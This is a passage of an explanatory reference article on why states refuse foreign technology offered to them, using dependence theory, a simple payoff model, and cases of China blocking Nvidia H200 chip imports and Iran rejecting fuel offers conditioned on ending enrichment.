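# When states refuse foreign technology they have been offered: cases from chips, nuclear fuel, satellite navigation and telecoms, and what they suggest for AI

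## What it means to refuse an offered technology

States sometimes refuse foreign technology that a supplier is ready to sell or give them, often because relying on it would let the supplier and its government put pressure on them. Governments have had to weigh such offers of computer chips, reactor fuel, satellite navigation, telecom equipment, missile defence and locks for nuclear weapons, and now have to weigh offers of artificial intelligence.

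Some refusals are puzzling because the state had long been short of the technology it refused. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the American chipmaker Nvidia could sell one of its stronger chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but eleven months later about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping the chip to China without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

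A government in that position could have accepted the chips and kept developing its own. Fear of dependence is a good reason to maintain a domestic alternative, but less obviously a reason to refuse the foreign product.

### Four terms

From here on, refusal means that a state or its regulators turn down a technology that the supplier is willing and legally able to provide. China's hold on bulk imports of the H200 is an example. The definition excludes cases where a company declines to buy because the price is too high or where the supplier's own government bars the sale.

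Hedging means accepting a foreign technology while building or keeping a domestic alternative. European countries use GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and also run their own, Galileo.

When a supplier withholds a technology, the other state has nothing to refuse. For example, the US government still bars Nvidia from selling its newer Blackwell chips to China.

A conditional offer requires the recipient to give something up, often its own programme to make the technology. In 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran an assured supply of reactor fuel if it would give up making its own.

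A state's refusal of a technology and a supplier's decision to withhold it can look alike, since in both cases the technology never arrives. But a refusal is evidence about what the recipient fears and what sort of offer it might have accepted, while withholding is evidence only about the supplier. Public statements make the two harder to tell apart, because a government can loudly reject a product it had no chance of getting, and a supplier can advertise an open offer on terms it knows the other side will not accept.

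One government can also do several of these things at once. China refused the bulk of the H200s while hedging on a small scale. AsiaOne reported that the authorities held back most of the chips, but that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000.

### How a supplier gains power over a buyer

The classic account of dependence is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert Hirschman, who had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Hirschman separated two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. Through the supply effect, a state gets goods it would otherwise lack, including goods it needs for war. Through the influence effect, a state can win concessions by threatening to stop trade that its partner would suffer from losing. The threat is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and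 more painful the trade would be to replace.

When a state buys a critical technology, it gains the use of that technology (the supply effect) and the seller gains leverage over the buyer (the influence effect). Imported reactor fuel, for example, helps the buyer generate electricity but also lets the exporter threaten to cut off the fuel. A state that refuses gives up the supply effect to deny the seller the influence effect, which is worthwhile only if that influence is dangerous enough to justify the loss.

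How much a country imports is a poor guide to that danger. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces to older literature the idea that a country's dependence depends on how well it could substitute if the trade stopped, and notes that most later empirical work used observed trade flows as a proxy. A country can buy most of its wheat from one seller and be fairly safe, because others sell wheat, but a lack of a few specialised machine parts can stop a factory. AI chips are closer to the machine parts. Even where a rival chip exists, switching to it may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. So in a cut-off, where the supplier or its government ends supply after the buyer has come to rely on it, the buyer can lose more than the product was worth to it,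 because it also loses much of what it had built around the product.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Global finance and information networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers connect to whoever is already well connected, and because running everything through a few centres is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that flows through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

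A state also needs domestic institutions that let it use the hub. The United States and its allies could both collect information from SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, and cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States collected vast amounts of information through American companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off. A market without a hub gives a state little to weaponise. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has enough sellers that no single point controls the market.

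For a state considering a foreign product, the chokepoint effect is the fear of being cut off. The panopticon effect is closely related to the hidden function, a feature that would let the supplier spy, track the technology or disable it. American officials suspected that equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE had such features. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States' move to exclude ZTE from global supply chains appears to have pushed the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. They expect such reactions in general, because states stay in a network while its benefits exceed its drawbacks, and every use of the network as a weapon adds to the drawbacks.

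Some statistical evidence supports the idea that states act before a cut-off happens. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured the power that countries held over each other through trade across 20 years, giving more weight to dependence on goods that are hard to replace. They found that when relations between two countries worsen, the countries adjust their trade to build up power in anticipation of disputes. The size of an economy is an unreliable guide to this power. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China has an outsized amount and the United States has less than its economy would suggest. These are broad trade patterns, though, and a government can shift its trade a good deal without refusing an offer.

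Hirschman later thought that his 1945 book had made dependence look too permanent. *Beyond asymmetry*, his 1978 essay of self-criticism, argues that the dependent country pays far more attention to the relationship than the dominant one does, and so works harder to get out than the dominant country works to keep it in.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) estimates that a dominant state's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the entire supply of an input, with the last few per cent mattering most. A country can therefore gain much of the available security by keeping a modest alternative while still buying most of what it needs from the dominant supplier. Spreading purchases creates redundancy and reduces efficiency, as *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) notes, and Clayton and colleagues warn that countries which all do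 it without coordinating break up world trade more than is good for any of them. Even so, the estimate supports hedging and makes refusal look excessive.

### Why fear of a cut-off leads to hedging

A small model makes the point exact. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works above.

Suppose the foreign product is worth 100 to a state. The state could build a home product worth 60 at a cost of 20. If the supplier cuts off a state that has no substitute, the state loses the 100 the product was worth and a further 50 from disruption. The probability of a cut-off is *p*. The state has three options.

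- If it only buys, it can expect 100 − 150*p*.
- If it buys and also builds, it starts from 80, since it has paid 20 for the home programme. After a cut-off it falls back on the home product and loses 40, the difference in quality. It can expect 80 − 40*p*.
- If it refuses and builds, it gets 60 − 20 = 40, whatever the supplier does.

| Probability of a cut-off | Buy only | Buy and build (hedging) | Refuse and build |
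|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 76 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.75 | −12.5 | 50 | 40 |

A state that trusts its supplier should simply buy. Once *p*, the chance of a cut-off, passes about 0.18 (20 divided by 110), the home programme is worth its cost as insurance, and the best choice is to hedge by both buying and building. Hedging beats refusing unless the cut-off is certain, because the hedging state has everything the refusing state has, plus the better product for as long as the supply lasts. Both states pay to build, so the advantage of hedging is 40 × (1 − *p*), the gap in quality multiplied by the chance that supply continues. Even a state that puts the chance of a cut-off at 90 per cent gains 4 by buying in the meantime.

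The same numbers apply to Hirschman's influence effect, in which the supplier only has to threaten a cut-off. If the cut-off were otherwise certain, a state that has only bought would concede up to 150 to avoid it, while a state that has also built would concede no more than 40. Hedging therefore removes most of the supplier's leverage and gives it less reason to make threats.

So fear of a cut-off alone explains hedging but not refusal. A government that says it turned a technology down because the supplier might one day stop supplying it has not fully explained its decision.

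### What tips a state into refusal

Refusal makes sense when something spoils the option of buying and building together.

A conditional offer can make refusal the better choice. If the supplier will sell only to a state that gives up its home programme, the state cannot hedge and must choose between buying only and refusing. Buying only yields 100 − 150*p*, where *p* is the probability of a cut-off, and refusing yields 40, so the state should refuse once *p* exceeds 0.4. At 0.25 it should still accept, with 62.5 against 40. The decision depends on how much the state trusts the supplier, so two suppliers who offer identical terms can get different answers. A supplier can make its offer worth accepting by making a cut-off less likely or less harmful, for example with a reserve of fuel that it does not control.

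The timing of the offer also matters. If the state has already built its home product when the offer comes, the 20 is spent either way, so refusing is now worth 60 and the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.27. A state therefore needs much more trust to abandon a finished programme than to agree not to start one.

The other reason a state may refuse a technology is that buying it can itself do harm. Imports can take customers from a home industry, which then loses the revenue and practice it needs to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made nearly this argument from the seller's side. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he holds that sales to China will make the country dependent on American technology and that bans will force its chipmakers to innovate. Nvidia has a financial interest in lawmakers believing this,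 and many of them don't. But a Chinese official who did believe it would have a reason to keep the chips out.

A hidden function does a different kind of harm. If the supplier can read data from the equipment or switch it off, a domestic alternative protects only the systems that run on it, and every foreign unit still in use remains exposed.

At *p* = 0.25, hedging is worth 70 and refusing 40, so refusing beats hedging once the harm from buying exceeds 30. The harm also applies to a state that buys without building, since it has lost its home industry altogether and runs the same suspect equipment. Buying without building is worth 62.5 before the harm is subtracted, so it falls below refusing once the harm exceeds 22.5. Refusing therefore beats both alternatives only when the harm exceeds 30.

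Fear of a cut-off cannot by itself lead a state to refuse, but it lowers the amount of harm from imports needed to make refusal the better choice. When the alternative is hedging, refusing is better if the harm exceeds 40 × (1 − *p*), which is 30 when the probability of a cut-off is 0.25 and 10 when it is 0.75. A better home product also lowers this threshold. If the home product were worth 90 instead of 60, the threshold at *p* = 0.25 would be 7.5. But a young industry is the easiest to stifle, so the harm from imports may be largest when the home product is weakest, and states won't necessarily refuse mainly when they have nearly caught up. The model doesn't show which of these effects matters more in a given case.

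Harm of this kind usually grows with volume. A few million foreign chips might ruin a domestic chipmaker but a few thousand will not, so a government may sensibly admit some and block the rest.

A state that refuses a technology may also have to overrule its own companies. A company choosing a supplier compares products and prices, and has little reason to consider how its purchase affects the country's industry or exposure to foreign pressure. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes how a powerful state can exploit a similarly narrow calculation. When it pressures foreign firms directly, each firm considers only what it would lose by giving in, which can be much less than the concession is worth to the state demanding it. A government that expects such pressure has grounds to stop purchases its firms would find profitable.

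### Motives outside the model

In the model, a single state makes one decision by weighing how useful the product is and how secure its supply would be. Real governments have other motives, some of which would change the result.

Prestige is one reason to refuse, though it matters less than people often suppose. A state can take pride in making a technology at home even if it also buys the foreign version, so prestige favours refusal only when accepting the foreign product would itself be embarrassing.

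A refusal can also be a bargaining move. A government may turn down a chip in the hope of being offered a better one, or reject one set of conditions in the hope of milder ones. At the time, this looks the same as a firm refusal, and observers can distinguish the two only by what the government does after the terms improve.

Domestic politics also affects the decision, because home manufacturers gain when the state keeps a foreign rival out, while the companies that would have used the product lose. Hirschman saw that trade creates groups with a stake in keeping the supplier friendly, and Farrell and Newman likewise expect a state's ability to resist pressure to depend partly on its independence from the businesses that profit from the network. Two states facing the same offer and the same risk could answer differently because different lobbies influenced the minister.

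The wish for a weapon is the hardest motive for refusing to deal with. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, which produces reactor fuel and, taken further, material for a bomb. For a state that wants the bomb, or wants to be able to build one quickly, the home programme is worth far more than the fuel it makes. If the programme's value is 130 instead of 60, refusing is worth 110, which is more than the 100 from a perfectly reliable foreign supply. Such a state would turn down any offer that required it to stop enriching, however good the guarantee, and would have every reason to say it feared a cut-off.

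## China and Nvidia's AI chips

Between 2022 and 2026 the United States barred Nvidia's best chips from China, allowed weaker ones, barred those too, allowed them again and then offered a much stronger one. Chinese officials had to respond to each change. Because the buyer and supplier stayed the same while the offer changed, the order of events is evidence about why China refused.

### The H20 and the charge of hidden functions

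The Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China because it feared they would strengthen China's military and erode the American lead in AI, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia responded by making slower versions for China. The administration extended its rules to cover those in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. Chinese companies bought the slower chips in large numbers, and their government did not stop them.

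In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 too. Three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could not sell. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the plan was to sell China only the United States' fourth-best chip, and enough of them for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

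On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put location tracking into exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It offered no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches.

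In August, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government and security work, Bloomberg reported. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that regulators had therefore looked for ways to limit purchases. In September, the regulator told companies to stop buying another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, even though Nvidia had designed it for China, according to CryptoRank's *China says it's open to talks with Nvidia*. Asked about the order, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to maintain dialogue and opposed discriminatory practices but did not elaborate, according to Reuters' *China says it is willing to maintain dialogue*.

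### The H200: permission without deliveries

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than those already on offer. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the change into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such chips, but it now agreed to review applications case by case.

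Under the terms of the offer, a seller had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so chips bound for China had to pass through the United States first, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

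Signs of refusal came within days. On 12 December David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited news reports and said "they're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). In early January, just as Nvidia was describing demand as "quite high", the Chinese government reportedly asked technology companies to pause their planned purchases (Carroll, *Nvidia's chips are back in China?*, 2026). A week later officials told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country and told companies to buy it only if they had to, according to GMT Eight's *China Blocks Arrival of Newly Approved Nvidia Chips H200* (2026).

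Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China by late February, a US official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). US paperwork could still have been the cause then, but that explanation was hard to defend by May, when the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms and no chips had arrived. After a summit with President Xi Jinping that month, Trump told reporters that Beijing had turned down the purchases because it wanted to develop Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

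In July Beijing partly relented, telling Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

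| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Suppliers sought US permission to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| Washington approved, same period | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's possible total for imports, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Deliveries to each of several large Chinese companies | about 10,000 |

The first two figures come from licensing data that a House committee released in November, and they cover both Nvidia's chip and AMD's equivalent. Washington had approved only about a quarter of what suppliers asked for, so American limits reduced what China could have bought. But Beijing's reported total was less than a quarter of what Washington had approved. For the chips with an American licence, the Chinese government was the main obstacle.

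Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, AsiaOne reported. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, well above "trivial" but far below the stock in Hong Kong. The revenue is still compatible with the reported block, because a chip can be sold without having reached the mainland.

### How Beijing keeps the chips out

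Chinese officials control imports of Nvidia's H200 through customs instructions, private meetings with companies and import approvals that they can grant in any quantity, but China has not published a ban. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that a company seeking approval has to explain why it needs the Nvidia chip instead of a Chinese one.

Officials also distinguish between two uses of the chips. Training builds an AI model and can keep thousands of chips working in close coordination for weeks. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, divides more easily among weaker chips. Beijing offered to let in H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne. In the payoff model above, this is close to hedging in training and refusal in inference.

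James reports that most of the chips each company may buy under its American licence have to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. These limits may partly explain the stockpile there.

The import limits are part of a much older policy of making chips at home. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones. The fund increases the supply of Chinese chips, and the data centre rule gives their makers customers.

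Informal restrictions are useful to the government imposing them because it can loosen them without repealing anything, as China did in July 2026, and because foreign governments have no text to challenge. China has also limited the European telecom suppliers Ericsson and Nokia unofficially. Such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials and company employees speaking to journalists, and the Chinese ministries concerned have not confirmed it.

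### Why Chinese companies still want the chips

The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip matches all of its capabilities, and it is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. Most AI engineers have learned to write code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes switching to another chip difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference.

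The hardware gap is also large. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers roughly 60 per cent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, according to the financial data site Fintool.

Prices in the unofficial market are a rough measure of companies' demand for the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were still barred, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules, with a total list price above $35 billion.

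Even state institutions have tried to get the H200. In November journalists asked China's foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought several of the chips. The ministry's spokesperson said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

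Chinese companies and the state have different incentives when choosing between Nvidia's chips and domestic ones. A company that trains on inferior domestic hardware immediately works more slowly and builds weaker models. The benefit, a stronger Chinese chip industry, comes years later and goes to every company, including competitors that kept buying from Nvidia. A rule that stops all the companies from buying Nvidia's chips removes that problem.

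But the state also wants its AI companies to keep up with American ones, and for now that takes Nvidia's chips. Analysts quoted by Feng described the July approvals as a "middle-ground solution" that eased a shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told the same reporters that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

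Beijing's refusal was easier for companies to accept because they could also use Nvidia's hardware abroad, without a Chinese import licence. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, referred at a hearing to reports that Chinese developers rent advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

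### Testing the explanations against the timing

Commentators have offered four reasons for China's refusal: it feared that its supply would be cut off, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, feared that the chips had hidden functions, or was using the refusal to bargain. Each reason predicts that Beijing would have tightened and relaxed its restrictions at different times.

China had good reason to expect a cut-off. Washington stopped sales in 2022, 2023 and April 2025. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January 2026, six weeks after Trump's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict sales again, despite White House opposition. Yet Chinese officials let companies buy Nvidia's slower chips after the 2022 and 2023 cut-offs. They began to refuse the chips only in the summer of 2025, when Washington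 was reopening sales.

A cut-off is also less damaging for chips than for fuel. A reactor needs new fuel, but an installed chip keeps working for years after the supplier stops selling. A government that feared only a cut-off should want its companies to stockpile, and Beijing did nearly the opposite. In a cut-off, companies would lose new supply, support, and the work they had put into Nvidia's software. Fear of those losses is a good reason to build Chinese chips, but it doesn't explain 600,000 chips sitting in Hong Kong.

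Protection of Chinese chipmakers fits the form of the refusal much better. Beijing asks buyers why they can't use a Chinese chip, steers them to Chinese chips for work those chips can handle, and allows Nvidia's where the domestic industry has least to offer. The number of chips involved also fits this explanation. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output, according to Fintool. The stock of H200s in Hong Kong is about as large as a year's production of Huawei's chip, and each H200 is considerably more powerful.

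Protecting domestic chipmakers can also explain the timing. In 2023 a ban on Nvidia's chips would have protected Chinese chipmakers that had little to sell. By 2025 Huawei had a usable product, and in March 2026 Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported an analyst's view that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

A serious objection is that if Chinese companies want more computing power than all available suppliers can provide, Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia's chips come in. But the Chinese chip industry probably needs engineers as well as sales. As long as companies can get Nvidia's chips, their engineers will write code for Nvidia's software, and Chinese chips will not get the heavy use that exposes faults and gets them fixed. Lutnick hoped this would happen.

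The order for 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards is harder to reconcile with the explanation that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers. Weaker cards compete with Chinese chips more directly than the H200 does, and Beijing stopped purchases of a comparable card in September 2025. The reports describe orders, not deliveries, so Beijing may still block the cards. If it lets most of them in, protection will look like a much weaker explanation.

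The timing of the hidden-function complaint is suspicious. Chinese companies had been buying the H20 for more than a year before April 2025 without a public warning from the regulator, which acted two weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales. But there was also a new reason to worry, because in May 2025 American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a version. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act*).

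Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. This shows that Nvidia has both the means and an official reason to find out where its chips are, though the company disclosed the technology openly and it is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. The US requirement that H200s pass through an American laboratory gives suspicious Chinese officials another reason to worry.

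If hidden functions were Beijing's main concern, though, we would expect it to keep the chips out of sensitive systems and worry less about the total number. The August 2025 notices fit that pattern, since they were strictest about government work. The 2026 limits fit it less well, because they fell on commercial companies, some of which the government allowed to install the chip. Beijing was probably worried about hidden functions in government systems, but used that worry as a convenient justification for limits elsewhere.

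Some observers initially saw China's refusal as bargaining. Reva Goujon, of the research firm Rhodium Group, said in January that Beijing was trying to see what larger concessions it could get. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that Beijing thought Washington was desperate to sell. That belief had some basis, as Kessler later pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

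Bargaining may have affected how loudly or how long Beijing refused Nvidia's chips, but it does not explain when Beijing relented. The history up to December 2025 also fits a bargaining explanation, because China turned down the H20 and four months later Washington offered a much better chip. But Beijing blocked that chip too. When it relaxed its position in July 2026, it was responding to a shortage of training capacity in China, not a better American offer. Washington had in fact tightened its rules on 31 May by applying licence requirements to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*.

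Chinese planners can't have learned much from Lutnick's remarks, since they had worried about American technology for years. The remarks more likely mattered in China's domestic politics. Once a US cabinet member had said on television that the sales were meant to create addiction, a Chinese official who wanted to approve them would have had to defend doing what the Americans hoped for.

### The argument in Washington

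Lutnick's remark was a blunt version of a respectable argument. Sacks backed the H200 decision as a way to challenge Huawei by bringing American competition into its home market. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In written testimony in December, he argued more generally that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia's software are not improving Huawei's.

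Opponents care more about what China would do with the computing power. Mast warned that the Chinese Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI if it had free access to Nvidia's chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). While promoting the bill that passed 42 to 2, he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The licensing data later showed approvals for 75,000 chips to Alibaba, 150,000 to Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, and together account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Huang of risking national security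 to raise Nvidia's profits.

Beijing's rationing weakens the case for selling Nvidia's chips to China more than it weakens the case against. Keeping China reliant on American chips would require large sales for ordinary commercial uses, where Beijing prefers Chinese chips. The sales it does allow are for training, where China is short of capacity and American chips help it most. In Hirschman's terms, China takes the supply effect where it needs it and limits the influence effect elsewhere. A defender of sales could reply that dependence on Nvidia's software is deepest in training, and that a few hundred thousand chips in the leading laboratories would give the United States more influence than millions in ordinary data centres. For this to work, Beijing would have to let in many more chips than it has.

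### The position in December 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against the remote use of American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China now have to identify their end users, and sellers face extra licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Beijing had itself spent a year keeping American chips out, but its objection is consistent with that policy if it wants to decide for itself how many of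 them China uses.

Nvidia announced its halt to H200 shipments the next day, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say whether it was permanent. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia was then facing a scandal over Huang's relationship with an executive whose former firm is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before and has since returned.

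As of early December, the United States still permits H200 sales under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips. New H200s are therefore being withheld from China, whatever Beijing would have decided. China's earlier refusal still matters for the chips in Hong Kong, if their owners remain free to send them on.

The November rule may soon test Beijing's motives better than anything has so far. If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of the computing power they rent abroad, and refusing chips at home will set China back more than it did in the summer. If Beijing then releases the chips stocked in Hong Kong, it will seem to be adjusting its limits to the shortage. If it still holds them back, it will be accepting slower progress in AI to help its chipmakers.

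## Iran and foreign nuclear fuel

China could have bought Nvidia's chips without closing any of its own chip factories, but Iran has rarely been offered nuclear fuel on similar terms. Since 2005, most governments that offered Iran reactor fuel have also asked it to stop making its own. Iran has rejected every offer with that condition, most recently days before the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. It has accepted foreign fuel that came without that condition.

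American officials have treated Iran's refusals as evidence that it wants a bomb. Iranian officials answer that foreign suppliers have let them down before, and both explanations could be true.

### Why enrichment serves both reactors and bombs

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs split to release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier, so centrifuges can separate the two by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb makers usually want about 90 per cent.

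Those figures make reactor fuel look much further from bomb material than it is. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing some 810 of the other atoms leaves reactor fuel, and removing about 180 more leaves bomb material.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left of the original 1,000 | Share of the work needed to reach 90% | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1,000 | 0% | natural uranium |
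| 3.67% | 190 | 64% | power reactors |
| 20% | 35 | 90% | some research reactors |
| 60% | 12 | 98% | no accepted civilian use |
| 90% | 8 | 100% | bombs |

The figures in the third column come from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming that the discarded uranium contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. By the same formula, a year's fuel for one large power reactor, about 25 tonnes, takes as much work as the material for two dozen bombs. So a plant much too small to keep a power station running can produce a bomb's worth of uranium every year.

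Enriching uranium is a large part of the work of building a nuclear weapon, so any state that enriches for fuel also acquires much of what it needs for a weapon. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working warhead. So a supplier that offers fuel on condition that the recipient stops enriching is asking it to give up the option of a weapon, whether or not it ever meant to build one.

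### Eurodif: a share in somebody else's plant

Iran's oldest grievance over foreign nuclear fuel predates the Islamic Republic. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government, which was planning a large fleet of nuclear power stations, took an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a consortium building an enrichment plant in southern France, and lent about $1 billion towards construction. In return Iran was to receive a tenth of the plant's output.

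After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. When it later revived the programme and wanted uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled in 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion including interest, and Iran kept its shares but got no uranium.

France could fairly say that Iran had broken the contract first, but Iran could also fairly say that it had part-owned an enrichment plant for more than a decade and never received any fuel from it. The practical damage was small because Iran had no working power reactor to supply. But Iranian officials concluded from the dispute that owning part of a plant abroad gave them no control over what it delivered, and they have cited it ever since.

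### Two Russian offers, one accepted

By 2005 Iran was building its own enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group had exposed three years earlier. Iran took only days to reject that year's European offer of assured fuel. Russia then proposed that Iran co-own an enrichment plant on Russian territory. Iran would help pay for the plant and receive fuel from it, but would not have access to the technology.

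Iranian officials negotiated for months and in February 2006 announced an agreement in principle. They also wanted to keep a small enrichment operation at home for research. This would have let Iran master the technology the plan was meant to keep from it. In March the foreign ministry dropped the proposal, and in April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

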